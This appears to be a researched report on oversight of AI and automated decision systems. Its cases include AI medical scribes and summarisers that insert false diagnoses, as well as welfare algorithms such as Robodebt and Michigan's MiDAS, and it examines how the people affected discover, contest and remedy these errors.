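# Oversight of AI when the people affected by its errors cannot see or check them

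## Who uses an AI output, who bears its errors and who checks it?

Lenders, employers, hospitals, courts and welfare agencies use AI systems to score people or to write records that others will use to judge them. A member of staff usually reads the output and acts on it. The person it concerns may learn only the result, and may never learn that AI was involved. The standard safeguard is human oversight, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines as people deliberately monitoring what a system does and stepping in when they see a risk. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems, which include those used for credit scoring, recruitment and decisions on benefits. Oversight depends on somebody noticing that an output is wrong, but the people it affects, who have the most reason to notice, often never see it.

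*UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) reports a case of this kind from London. A healthy man in his mid-twenties received a letter inviting him to a diabetic eye screening, a yearly check-up for people with diabetes, although he did not have diabetes. The diagnosis came from a summary in his medical record generated by Annie, an AI tool that helps general practices process incoming documents. He had recently been to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but the summary left this out and falsely listed chest pain, likely due to angina, Type 2 diabetes and several medicines with their doses. It also gave a made-up address for the hospital, "456 Care Road, Health City".

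The practice did have a human check. A member of staff who summarises records spotted the mistake and started correcting it, but got distracted and saved the original version. The patient at first thought the screening letter was an administrative error. At a routine blood test the next day, a nurse queried the diagnosis and they went through his history together. He requested his full record only after that, and found the entry marked as Annie's. A representative of the health service called the episode a one-off human error. Another health service employee told Nolan that such human errors are "fairly inevitable" when a system produces completely inaccurate summaries, and that many elderly or less literate patients might never know of a problem. This patient was lucky that the summary contained more than the false heart diagnosis, which would not have triggered an eye-screening letter on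 its own.

### The roles

The patient in this case is the *affected person*, whose treatment, liberty, money or opportunity depends on an AI output, whether or not they see it. The general practice is the *intermediary*, the professional or organisation that receives the output and acts on it. It is also the *deployer*, because it uses the system in its own work. Anima Health, the company behind Annie, is the *provider*, the organisation that builds or sells the system. The summariser was the *verifier*, the person or organisation expected to notice when an output is wrong. The eye-screening service was apparently a second intermediary, acting on a record from a tool it had not chosen.

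When an AI system's provider and deployer are separate companies, each can blame the other for its errors. Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, argued in a discrimination lawsuit that it only supplied a tool and that employers made the hiring decisions. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026), a study of 43 disputes over AI systems, reports that the court rejected this argument, but the case was still unresolved when the study was written.

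A person may also be formally responsible for checking an AI's output without actually checking it. AI scribes are programs that listen to a consultation and draft the notes. McDonald (2026), in *Lost in 'transcription'*, advises doctors in Australia that a scribe's notes count as the clinician's own, and that once the notes enter the record the clinician is deemed to have reviewed and approved them. This makes the clinician responsible for the notes but doesn't show that anyone read them. Gefen (2026), in *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record*, describes the case of Rebecca Green, who agreed to let her urologist use a scribe. After she had surgery for kidney stones, the urologist's letter to her family doctor said that she was microdosing psychedelic mushrooms, and that this might explain earlier bleeding around her kidney. She had never taken them. The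 urologist apologised and corrected the letter, but could not establish exactly how the claim had got in. Although Green knew that AI was taking the notes, she discovered the error only when she read the letter to her family doctor.

People who consult a chatbot for themselves are better placed to catch and challenge its errors than people who never see the output. They know what they asked, they can read the answer and they generally know whose service it is. They will miss plenty of errors, especially on subjects they know little about, but they can notice some and complain. When a user complained about the wellness chatbot of NEDA, an American eating disorders charity, a vice-president accused the user of fabricating the complaint, and the charity acknowledged the problem only under public scrutiny. Even so, Pi and colleagues list this among the disputes that ended within the year they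 began.

Being the user is only part of the explanation, though. The quick group also includes the algorithm that graded British A-level students in 2020, who were not its users. But the students knew what grades they had expected, the harm was immediate and easy to trace to a decision, and the authorities had a simple alternative available.

Pi and colleagues drew their cases from an incident database, earlier research and news coverage, so each one involves an error or a danger that somebody had already noticed and decided to challenge. The cases are good evidence of how challenges fail after discovery, but they cannot be used to estimate how many errors go undiscovered.

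### From notice to remedy

To get an error corrected, a person has to know that someone has made a decision about them and that AI played a part. They have to see the data and the reasoning, and be able to judge them. Then they need somewhere to complain, and a remedy if the complaint succeeds. In *Arguing with AI*, Diakopoulos (2026) describes a similar sequence, from discovering a harm to resolving it, and adds that it assumes the person challenging the decision has the power to demand an explanation. Things go wrong at every stage, and operators often refuse to give an explanation, or stall.

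In *Challenging the Machine*, a set of recommendations for American government agencies, Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) argue that people must be told AI was used in a decision before they can challenge its use. They warn that software often works in the background, supporting an official whose name is on the decision. Susan Neill-Fraser's case shows that a person can know about a decision without knowing that AI contributed to it. Neill-Fraser, a Tasmanian woman convicted of murder in 2010, has always maintained her innocence. After her release in 2022, a parole condition restricted what she could say about it to the media. Banks (2026) recounts in the commentary *AI injustice* that the Parole Board had used documents containing AI hallucinations (material the AI had made up), which came to light only through a challenge in the Supreme Court. Asking an agency directly whether it uses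 AI may not help either. The New York Police Department at first denied any institutional relationship with the face-recognition company Clearview AI, but investigative reporting later contradicted the denial.

**Access to the data and reasoning.** Teachers in Houston knew that their school district was rating them with EVAAS, a statistical model that estimates how much each teacher adds to pupils' results. Pi and colleagues note that claims of proprietary secrecy initially blocked the teachers' attempts to review the model. A teacher in that position cannot tell whether a low rating reflects a bad year or a flaw in the formula.

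**Ability to judge.** Green could reject the mushroom claim at once because it was about her own life. A wrong drug name is harder for a patient to spot. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* quotes a watchdog's warning that such mistakes may stay in the record "if the patient doesn't catch them". But to catch a mistake in a fluent, plausible note, the patient has to know already what it should have said. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes the same burden in automated decisions generally. Experts are responsible for showing that a model is reliable overall, but the layperson who receives a decision has to find the error in it.

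**Routes for complaint.** In a dispute over face recognition on São Paulo's metro, the city argued that Brazil's data protection law did not cover the system. The case was on appeal when Pi and colleagues wrote about it. If the city wins, passengers whom the cameras misidentify will have one fewer law to complain under. Even where people have a way to complain, many cannot use it. Landau and colleagues cite the cost of a lawyer, the shortage of free legal help, and the paperwork and time off work that even an ordinary benefits appeal requires.

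**Remedy.** In Idaho, disabled people challenged cuts that a budgeting formula had made to their support under Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The state claimed that the formula was a trade secret. The claimants then argued instead that Idaho had denied them a meaningful opportunity to contest the cuts, and in 2017 they secured a court-ordered replacement for the formula. Pi and colleagues follow the dispute over fourteen years, by the end of which the state had still not fully put the new system in place.

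### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

So far the errors have been plain falsehoods. Many AI systems instead produce a *score*, a number that estimates something the organisation cannot observe directly, such as the probability that an applicant will default on a loan. A *threshold* turns the score into a decision. Suppose that 1,000 people apply for a loan, that 100 of them would in fact default, and that the lender refuses everyone whose estimated risk is above 20%. A *false positive* is a person whom the system wrongly flags: the lender refuses them, though they would have repaid. A *false negative* is a person whom it wrongly passes, who gets the loan and defaults. The results might look like this, with a laxer threshold of 30% alongside:

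| | Refuse above 20% risk | Refuse above 30% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants refused | 150 | 90 |
| of whom would have repaid (false positives) | 85 | 40 |
| Applicants accepted | 850 | 910 |
| of whom default (false negatives) | 35 | 50 |

If the lender moves the threshold to 30%, it rejects 45 fewer good applicants but approves 15 more who default. Unless it improves the model, it can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, conclude that whoever sets a threshold has accepted some wrong decisions in advance, and that how much of this risk to take is an ethical choice.

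The lender will find out about only one of these kinds of error. At the 20% threshold, its accounts will show the 35 defaults but not the 85 wrong refusals, because an applicant without a loan has nothing to repay. Those 85 people get the same letter as the 65 whom the lender was right to refuse, and cannot be certain that they would have repaid. In another example from Freiesleben and colleagues, a school's software wrongly accuses a student of cheating. She knows for certain that the accusation is false, but may have no way to prove it.

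Thresholds account for only some of the mistakes. Landau and colleagues also list biased or irrelevant training data, software that does not accurately reflect the law it applies, wrong information about the individual, and officials who misread an unclear recommendation. A checker who looks only for bad data in one person's file will miss most of these problems.

### Explanation, contestation and recourse

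People who receive an adverse decision, such as a loan refusal of the sort Diakopoulos describes, may want different things from the organisation that made it. An *explanation* is an account of why the decision was made, for example that the applicant's debts were too high relative to income. *Contestation* is a claim that the decision was wrong and that the bank should reverse it, perhaps because the bank had the wrong figure for those debts. *Recourse* means treating the first decision as correct and changing one's own circumstances so that a future decision comes out differently, for instance by paying off a debt and applying again.

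The difference between recourse and contestation affects how far a person can rely on the organisation's help. Huang and Grote observe that recourse is cooperative, whereas contestation sets the person against the organisation, and an organisation that fears liability or a loss of trust may prefer that nobody finds the error. They also distinguish evidence good enough to trigger a review from evidence good enough to overturn the decision. An applicant who can show that a debt on file belongs to someone else has a fair claim to a review, but whether the refusal should be overturned depends on what the score would have been without that debt, which the applicant usually cannot calculate.

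### Who is in a position to catch the error?

The main question about any of these arrangements is whether the person it relies on to catch errors has the access, knowledge, motive and authority to do so. Access means seeing the output and something to check it against. Knowledge means being able to tell when the output is wrong. Even conscientious staff can have a weak motive to check because, as Gaube and colleagues note, productivity targets may reward them for accepting AI outputs quickly. Without authority, a person who spots a mistake can only report it and hope that someone else corrects it. Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that give people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm".

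*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), a philosophical and legal analysis, arrives at a similar list: an overseer is effective if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access (sufficient knowledge of the system and the situation), fitting intentions and self-control. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) takes self-control to include keeping one's attention on the task, and in London the summariser's attention failed. The summariser had the document open, recognised the mistake, was trying to fix it and had the power to save the corrected version. The patient had the strongest motive of anyone to correct the summary and knew he was not diabetic, but he had not seen it and could not have changed it himself if he had.

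## How have wrong automated benefit decisions come to light?

The fullest record of how people discover wrong automated decisions comes from welfare agencies, because courts, auditors and official inquiries later examined the files. The five main cases are Robodebt in Australia, a fraud-detection system called MiDAS in Michigan, the childcare benefits affair in the Netherlands, and disputes over home care for disabled people in Idaho and Arkansas. Most of the programs were simple. Robodebt's central error was a division, and a federal judge called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". Only the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model. Anyone with the formula and the claimant's records could have checked most of the other decisions by hand, yet the errors lasted for years.

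### Averaged pay and false debts

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The government began Robodebt in 2015 as a budget measure to recover supposed overpayments going back to the financial year 2010–11. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme later found that the scheme relied heavily on *income averaging*. Officials took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year and compared the result with what the person had reported.

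For example, a student might earn $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then earn nothing and claim benefit for the other 13. Under simplified rules, the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200. The student's income for the year is $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight.

| While on benefit | Actual earnings | Averaged earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | $0 | $1,000 |
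| Reduction in benefit | $0 | $400 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $500 | $100 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | $6,500 | $1,300 |
| Debt, if the student received $6,500 | $0 | $5,200 |

The student has reported everything correctly and owes nothing, but gets a bill for $5,200. Averaging would have given the right answer if the student had earned $1,000 every fortnight. It fails for people with irregular work, who are common among benefit claimants. In *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, published in The Conversation, Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, explains that averaging suits students particularly badly because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

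Claimants under the robodebt scheme received a debt notice, and some then heard from debt collectors. To disprove a debt from 2010–11, they would have needed payslips at least four years old. According to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*, the government raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people and that the 2020 settlement with victims was worth $1.2 billion.

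Michigan's unemployment agency made much the same mistake over a shorter period. Its system, MiDAS, introduced around 2013, compared claimants' records with their employers' reports. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan explains that when an employer had not itemised a worker's weekly pay, MiDAS divided the quarter's total equally among its 13 weeks. A worker who earned $7,800 in six weeks and then lost the job would appear to be earning $600 a week while on benefit.

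In Michigan, though, a discrepancy like this could lead to a finding of fraud. The same court describes the process in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire and recorded intentional fraud by default if no answer came within 10 or 14 days. Certain multiple-choice answers had the same result, even if the claimant also indicated that any false information was unintentional. The program could not determine what the claimant had intended. The penalty was two to four times the overpayment, and the state could take it from tax refunds and wages. The notices gave a reason for the overpayment but not for the belief that the claimant had lied. Many people learned of the finding only after the 30-day appeal period had passed.

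Kristen Mendyk, one of the plaintiffs, had moved, and the questionnaires and findings went to her old address. The agency billed her for $32,748, including $22,702 in penalties. She accepted that she had misreported her wages but said it was a mistake, and MiDAS could not assess intent. Her file marked each step as automatic, and the steps had gone through within seconds of each other, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. But an agency witness who reviewed the file thought an examiner had made the findings.

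A consulting firm had advised the agency to have an examiner review the program's recommendations. Under the proposal, the examiner would have needed a manager's approval only to disagree with the program. Many claimants got less review than this.

The agency stopped automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 and later reviewed 62,784 cases in which nobody had appealed. MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017) reports that the program had decided 40,195 of these cases and that the agency reversed 85% of those decisions. In *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the agency said that it had so far reversed 47.5% of the cases that staff had worked on, and that 72% of these reversals were due to averaged quarterly wages. Staff could apply the same decision rules as the program, so having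 a person handle a case did not necessarily change how it was decided.

Besides the $20.8 million in refunds, the State of Michigan (2022) agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action that had taken seven years. The settlement left out anyone from whom the state first collected money before 9 March 2015.

### Care hours from a formula

Idaho and Arkansas used formulas to decide how much help disabled people could have at home. In Idaho, an assessor recorded what a person needed, and software turned the answers into an annual budget. The software started from a fixed sum and raised or lowered it for each answer. One woman's budget started at $24,476.75. Among other changes, the software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation.

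The error was in how the state had set those amounts. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), found that the state had started with 3,512 participants' records and discarded about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Further losses left only 733 that its statistical software could use, and one region was substantially under-represented. State employees estimated that the tool gave too small a budget to 10% to 15% of the programme's roughly 3,600 participants, or about 360 to 540 people. The state replied that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed, which does not help people whose needs are well above average.

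When Idaho changed the formula in 2011, many budgets fell. The notices listed the new amount but no reason for the reduction, according to Midpage, a legal research service. A 2014 court order restored an estimated $16 million in assistance, according to *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance to adults* by the ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group that brought the case.

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas decided how many hours of care a person needed. After that, the nurse still asked more than 280 questions, but an algorithm sorted the person into one of 23 groups, each with a set number of hours. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices* reports that the state's own review found 47% of beneficiaries, about 4,000 people, had lost hours. The director of the responsible division and senior staff testified that they could not explain the algorithm and knew of nobody in the department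 who could. The vendor had also installed a version of the software that left out diabetes, and had miscoded cerebral palsy. These errors gave hundreds of people the wrong hours, mostly too few.

Arkansas had a reason for wanting a formula. Federal officials had approved the programme on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool, as the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information* explains. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled-care tool* quotes an email in which federal officials later refused to let the state go back to "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion". A formula can protect claimants from inconsistent assessments by nurses, provided somebody can check whether it works.

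### The due-process argument

The US Constitution forbids states from taking a person's property without due process of law. Bellovin, in *Contestability*, traces the application of this rule to welfare to *Goldberg v. Kelly*, a 1970 case in which the Supreme Court sided with New Yorkers whose payments the city had stopped without a full hearing. The government must disclose the evidence behind a decision to stop payments so that the person can show that the evidence is untrue.

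Building on this, the Idaho court reasoned that benefits are a form of property, so the state owes a person fair procedures before cutting them. How much procedure it owes depends on three things: what the person stands to lose, how likely a mistake is and how much added safeguards would help, and what those safeguards would cost the government. An unreliable formula makes mistakes more likely, which strengthens the case for a proper appeal.

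Idaho's appeal process was weak. Reviewers could raise a budget only if a person's "health and safety" required it, but the state had never defined the phrase and did not explain its refusals. Nearly 39% of participants had no legal guardian. When lawyers asked how people without family or a volunteer helper managed to appeal, a programme manager said she wasn't aware of the state doing anything to help them.

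Participants also could not use the scoring booklet as evidence at a hearing, although a difference of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. The publisher feared that copying would cost it sales and that people would learn to give the answers that scored best. The judge held that the risk of wrongful cuts outweighed these concerns, and suggested disclosing only the scoring pages, under a court order protecting them. The same dispute arose over the manual for a possible replacement tool. The ACLU of Idaho (2023) reports that another judge ruled in 2023 that keeping the manual from participants throughout an appeal "defies logic".

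In the 2016 ruling, the judge held that the tool's unreliability itself violated due process, and ordered the state to plan improvements and regular testing. Arkansas claimants won on narrower grounds. In November 2016 a federal court ruled on the notices sent to one claimant, Ethel Jacobs. In state court, claimants won by arguing that Arkansas had not properly told the public about the formula before adopting it, so the 2018 ruling barred the formula only until the state adopted it properly. Legislators then told the state to drop the formula, but its replacement classified 30% of people on the programme as entirely ineligible for care, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the claimants' side.

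### A Dutch model with officials behind it

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the Dutch tax authority used a model to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of being inaccurate. Officials then examined the claims with the highest scores. In principle, this review was the human check that Michigan's consultants had recommended.

The Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay thousands of euros, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). Its model used nationality, which the data protection authority ruled unlawful and discriminatory in July 2020. The tax office shut the model down that month, according to an inquiry published by the Eerste Kamer (2024), the Dutch senate.

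The tax office also kept a secret list of 270,000 suspected fraudsters (Dutch News, 2021). According to an article archived by the AI Incident Database, people could not find out why they were on the list or defend themselves, and being on it raised their risk score for childcare benefit. An untested suspicion could therefore help trigger an investigation.

The model caused only part of the harm. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* cites an August 2013 warning from ministry officials that full repayment was a harsh penalty for uninformed parents. A more accurate model would have sent fewer innocent people to be checked but would not have softened the penalty. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, and the data protection authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million that November.

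### Who found the errors

The officials who reviewed individual decisions did not bring the fault to public attention in any of the five affairs. In the Netherlands, a daycare centre in Almere and a childminding agency in Eindhoven took their concerns to the data protection authority. Dutch News' *Tax office accused of racial profiling in daycare fraud investigations* (2019) describes how this led to an investigation, which the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws reported in May 2019, nearly six years after the ministry officials' warning.

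Michigan claimants sued in 2015, about two years after MiDAS began, and local reporters ran a series on false accusations. One of the state auditor's 2016 reports found that the unemployment agency needed to tell people more clearly why it was accusing them, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). Congressman Sander Levin then asked for a review of past cases.

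In Idaho and Arkansas, the errors came to light once lawyers could question the people who understood the formula. Idaho's claimants sued in 2012, and the state's research analyst gave the details of the discarded records in sworn testimony. By March 2016 the judge had awarded the claimants' lawyers $400,234 in fees. The lawsuit also delayed repairs to the tool, because the state, on legal advice, stopped testing it during the case. In Arkansas, the system's founder worked out one client's result during the 2016 federal trial and found that it differed from the result given by the state's software, a mistake nobody in the department had caught until then.

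Victims, public servants, community organisations and legal experts repeatedly raised concerns about Australia's Robodebt scheme, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. In numerous cases, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears challenges to government decisions, rejected the use of income averaging to calculate debts. The tribunal could correct the debt in each case, but the government kept calculating other people's debts the same way. The scheme continued until 2019, when the Federal Court ruled it unlawful, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

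Elsewhere, too, successful appeals did not lead agencies to change the system. Michigan's auditor found that only 8% of appeals upheld the fraud finding, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). The agency could have responded by reopening everyone else's case, but tens of thousands of people who had not appealed had to wait for the later review. In Idaho, staff had raised 62% of the budgets they reconsidered, and the state then abolished reconsideration. People who ask for reconsideration are more likely than others to have a wrong budget, so 62% is not the formula's error rate, but it was still a good reason to test the formula.

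Landau and colleagues argue that agencies should track the number and nature of challenges, since a high rate may point to a flaw in the system. But a low success rate among those challenges is weak evidence that the system is sound. At one point, Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer who led the Arkansas case, counted 196 people who had appealed, of whom nine had won, mostly on procedural grounds. The department itself had not found the coding error, so claimants could hardly have pointed to it.

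Many of these problems also apply to machine learning, including unexplained notices, short deadlines, and staff who can't or don't question a result. Finding the fault is likely to be harder because there may be no rule to read or calculation to redo. Landau and colleagues recommend that agencies keep the exact version of a system and its records so that they can reproduce a decision if somebody challenges it. Otherwise, even an expert witness may be unable to work out what happened in one claimant's case.

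A similar dispute is now under way in Nebraska. In 2026 Legal Aid of Nebraska and three other organisations challenged an assessment system on behalf of Nicholas Bessey, a man with developmental disabilities who relies on Medicaid services to live in the community. National Health Law Program's *Bessey v. Nebraska Department of Health and Human Services* alleges that the state uses an algorithm to cut home-care services for many people like him. The *First Amended Petition for Review of an Administrative Agency Decision* (2026), whose claims are unproven, asks a court to review the state's decision and block the practice. One of the organisations is TechTonic Justice, whose president, De Liban, is a lawyer who spent years challenging a similar system in Arkansas.

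## What can patients see of the AI used in their care?

A wrong entry in a medical record can go unnoticed by the patient for months, whereas benefit claimants usually knew something had happened because a payment fell or a bill arrived. Many medical record entries now start as AI drafts. About 40% of GPs in the UK have used an AI scribe, according to the University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients' experiences*. Other AI systems read scans, sort patients by urgency or warn hospital staff that a patient may be deteriorating, and their results go to staff first.

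Few patients are aware of AI scribes in their own care. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) reports a poll of 4,039 adults. Of the 2,795 who had had an appointment in the past year, nearly 90% weren't aware of any AI scribing. Many of them probably saw a clinician who didn't use it, but patients can't easily tell whether it is being used unless the clinician mentions it.

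### How an error travels

The false diabetes diagnosis that Nolan reported from London went through several stages before the patient saw any sign of it.

| Stage | Could the patient see the error? |
|---|---|
| Annie drafts a summary of an incoming document | No |
| A member of staff saves the uncorrected version | Only if he looked at his record |
| The screening service apparently acts on the diagnosis | No |
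| The invitation arrives | Yes, but he takes it for an administrative error |
| A nurse queries the diagnosis at a blood test | Yes, when they go through his notes together |

To catch the error before the letter came, he would have had to read his record with no reason to suspect a mistake. This error led only to an unnecessary invitation, but others can affect treatment. *AI Scribe Safety* (Sorin and Klang, 2026) points out that clinicians copy signed notes into later notes and summarise them in referrals, and that billing codes and other AI tools may also rely on them. If a note gives the wrong dose of a medicine, the next medication list may repeat it. A doctor who sees the same dose in both may take it as confirmed, and an insurer may use the note when deciding whether to pay for treatment. The patient might spot the wrong dose in the signed note or on the box of tablets, but may never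 see a referral that goes straight from one doctor to another.

### How often the drafts are wrong

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. An AI model proposed 13,678 possible errors and filtered out the less important ones, leaving 5,898. Two models then tried to refute each of these, with a third to break ties. This left 618 findings, with at least one in 31.3% of the notes. A physician on the research team and an independent clinician checked 33 of these findings between them and upheld 32.

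Two of the three AI scribes recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. In one call, the doctor said they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not. The note still included a physical examination section describing the patient's rash.

The 31.3% rate depends heavily on how strict the reviewers are. Fox and colleagues repeated the review on a fifth of the notes with a more lenient instruction, and the share of possible errors that the reviewing model accepted rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error. The strict standard also leaves out some real errors. The physician checked nine findings that the models had rejected and judged all nine to be genuine. The scribes had no access to a patient record, and having one might have stopped them from inventing names and dates. Without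 those errors, the rate is 24.8%.

The best figures for drafts about real patients come from a pilot at the University of California, Davis. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, asked 31 physicians to rate drafts from their own consultations in the summer of 2024. Of the 356 drafts they rated, 18% left out something the physician would have included, 11.5% contained something made up, and 9.3% misreported something from the conversation. Nineteen drafts (5.3%) contained an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it, such as a false statement that the patient had diabetes. If these drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 in the pilot contained such an error. But the physicians were volunteers judging their own consultations from memory, so they may have missed some errors.

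In Ontario, a public purchasing agency tested AI scribes before approving them for doctors to buy. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that all 20 approved scribes made mistakes on two simulated recordings. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed, and 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one test. Accuracy counted for 4% of a vendor's score, and a vendor could win approval with a zero for accuracy. Two recordings are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that approval did not mean a scribe could reliably record a prescription.

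Doctors' own notes contain errors too. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe vendor's study that found made-up content in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes of the same consultations. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes a comparison in which clinicians' notes were consistently better. Neither result shows whether patients end up with a worse record, because clinicians are supposed to correct the AI's draft before they sign it.

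### What clinicians correct before signing

NHS England guidance says staff must check a scribe's notes before adding them to the record. None of these studies compares the errors in a set of drafts with those left in the signed versions, so the share that clinicians catch is unknown. Researchers have instead measured how much clinicians edit the drafts. In the Davis pilot, the scribe's vendor had data on 960 notes, and physicians had signed 14.9% of them without changing a word, though some of those drafts may have been correct. On average, individual physicians changed from 1.9% to 69.3% of the words, which seems too wide a range for differences in the drafts alone to explain.

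Many edits fix matters of fact. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, a study of 200 consultations, found that clinicians most often edited orders for tests and procedures, followed by symptoms, prescriptions and diagnoses. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of 141 British GPs who use AI scribes, 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of their documents. In the same survey, 41% said they corrected nearly all their documents, and 16% said they corrected a tenth or fewer.

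Omissions are harder to catch than false statements because, as Sorin and Klang note, nothing in the text shows that something is missing, so the doctor has to remember the conversation well enough to notice. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, doctors added 18,140 words to 248 notes and deleted 2,274. Some of the additions were probably findings that nobody had said aloud, so they don't all count as the scribe's mistakes.

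Ontario did not require doctors to confirm in the software that they had checked a note. The auditor recommended such a step, and the purchasing agency agreed to look into whether it was feasible. The step would at least remind doctors to check, but a busy doctor could confirm without reading the note.

### What patients catch

Patients can act as a second check if they read the signed note. Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care*, surveyed patients at three US health systems in 2017, before AI scribes were common. Of the 22,889 respondents who had read at least one note in the past year, 4,830 (21.1%) said they had found a mistake. About a third of those called their worst mistake somewhat serious, and another tenth called it very serious. Only 21.7% of invited patients responded, and nobody checked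 their reports against other evidence, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

Patients described 356 of the very serious mistakes in enough detail to classify. Over half concerned a diagnosis or their medical history, and 14% concerned medicines or allergies. Another 6.7% concerned the physical examination, including examinations the patient said had never happened. Fox and colleagues also found examinations that never happened in AI notes of telephone calls, an error that a patient who was on the call is well placed to spot. Patients can also recognise a medicine they don't take. The Next Web describes a scribe's note that recorded a doctor telling a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor mentioned.

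Some patients are much better able than others to find mistakes in their medical notes. In Bell and colleagues' survey, 30.9% of those who worked in health care had found a mistake, compared with 19.4% of other patients. The figure was 25.6% for people with a master's degree or doctorate and 12.0% for those who had not studied beyond high school. Less educated patients probably recognise fewer of the errors, since their notes are unlikely to be more accurate. In one English case, an AI scribe turned a test result of "null demyelination" into demyelination, the nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis. The patient noticed because she was a health professional.

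When a patient needs an interpreter, an AI scribe can copy the interpreter's mistakes into the note. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated consultations containing 20 interpreting mistakes. One scribe carried 11 of them into the note, including eight of the ten mistakes in translating what the patient had said. The other carried over 12, including all ten of those. Patients know best what they meant, but many who need an interpreter will struggle to read a note in English and so to spot these mistakes.

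Finding an error doesn't always lead to a correction. *Errors, Omissions, and Offenses in the Health Record*, a national survey in Sweden, found that about 42% of patients who noticed an error or omission did nothing about it. Half of the respondents who had received mental health care reported an error, so many uncorrected errors may concern mental health history, which can affect how later clinicians treat a patient.

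Image readings are much harder for patients to check. One patient in Bell and colleagues' survey noticed that a pathology summary listed two cancerous lymph nodes while the full report listed three, a difference that changed the treatment options. The patient could compare the two documents but could not have counted the nodes on the slide. If AI and a radiologist both miss a tumour, the patient gets an ordinary all-clear. If a triage system ranks a patient too low, the patient waits a long time, and if a risk alert fails to go off, the patient has nothing to read. Most patients want a professional to do the checking. *Patient perspectives on the use of artificial intelligence in prostate cancer diagnosis* found that 91% of respondents wanted a radiologist to take a second look after a computer's diagnosis.

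### What the rules let patients know

The 21st Century Cures Act and the federal rules that followed it give US patients the right to read their notes through an online portal or app. Patients can also ask for a correction under HIPAA, the federal privacy rule, although the provider can refuse if it considers the record accurate. These rights cover the finished record but do not require a clinician to mark which parts AI wrote, and a signed note alone doesn't show what the clinician changed.

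Patients can still learn from their notes that AI was used. A patient is suing Sharp HealthCare in San Diego, alleging that a clinic used an AI scribe to record his appointment without consent. Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use* reports that he learned of the recording from his notes. The lawsuit also alleges that Sharp falsely documented patients' consent, as de Marco reports in *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (2025). If so, the record that alerted him to the recording was wrong about his consent.

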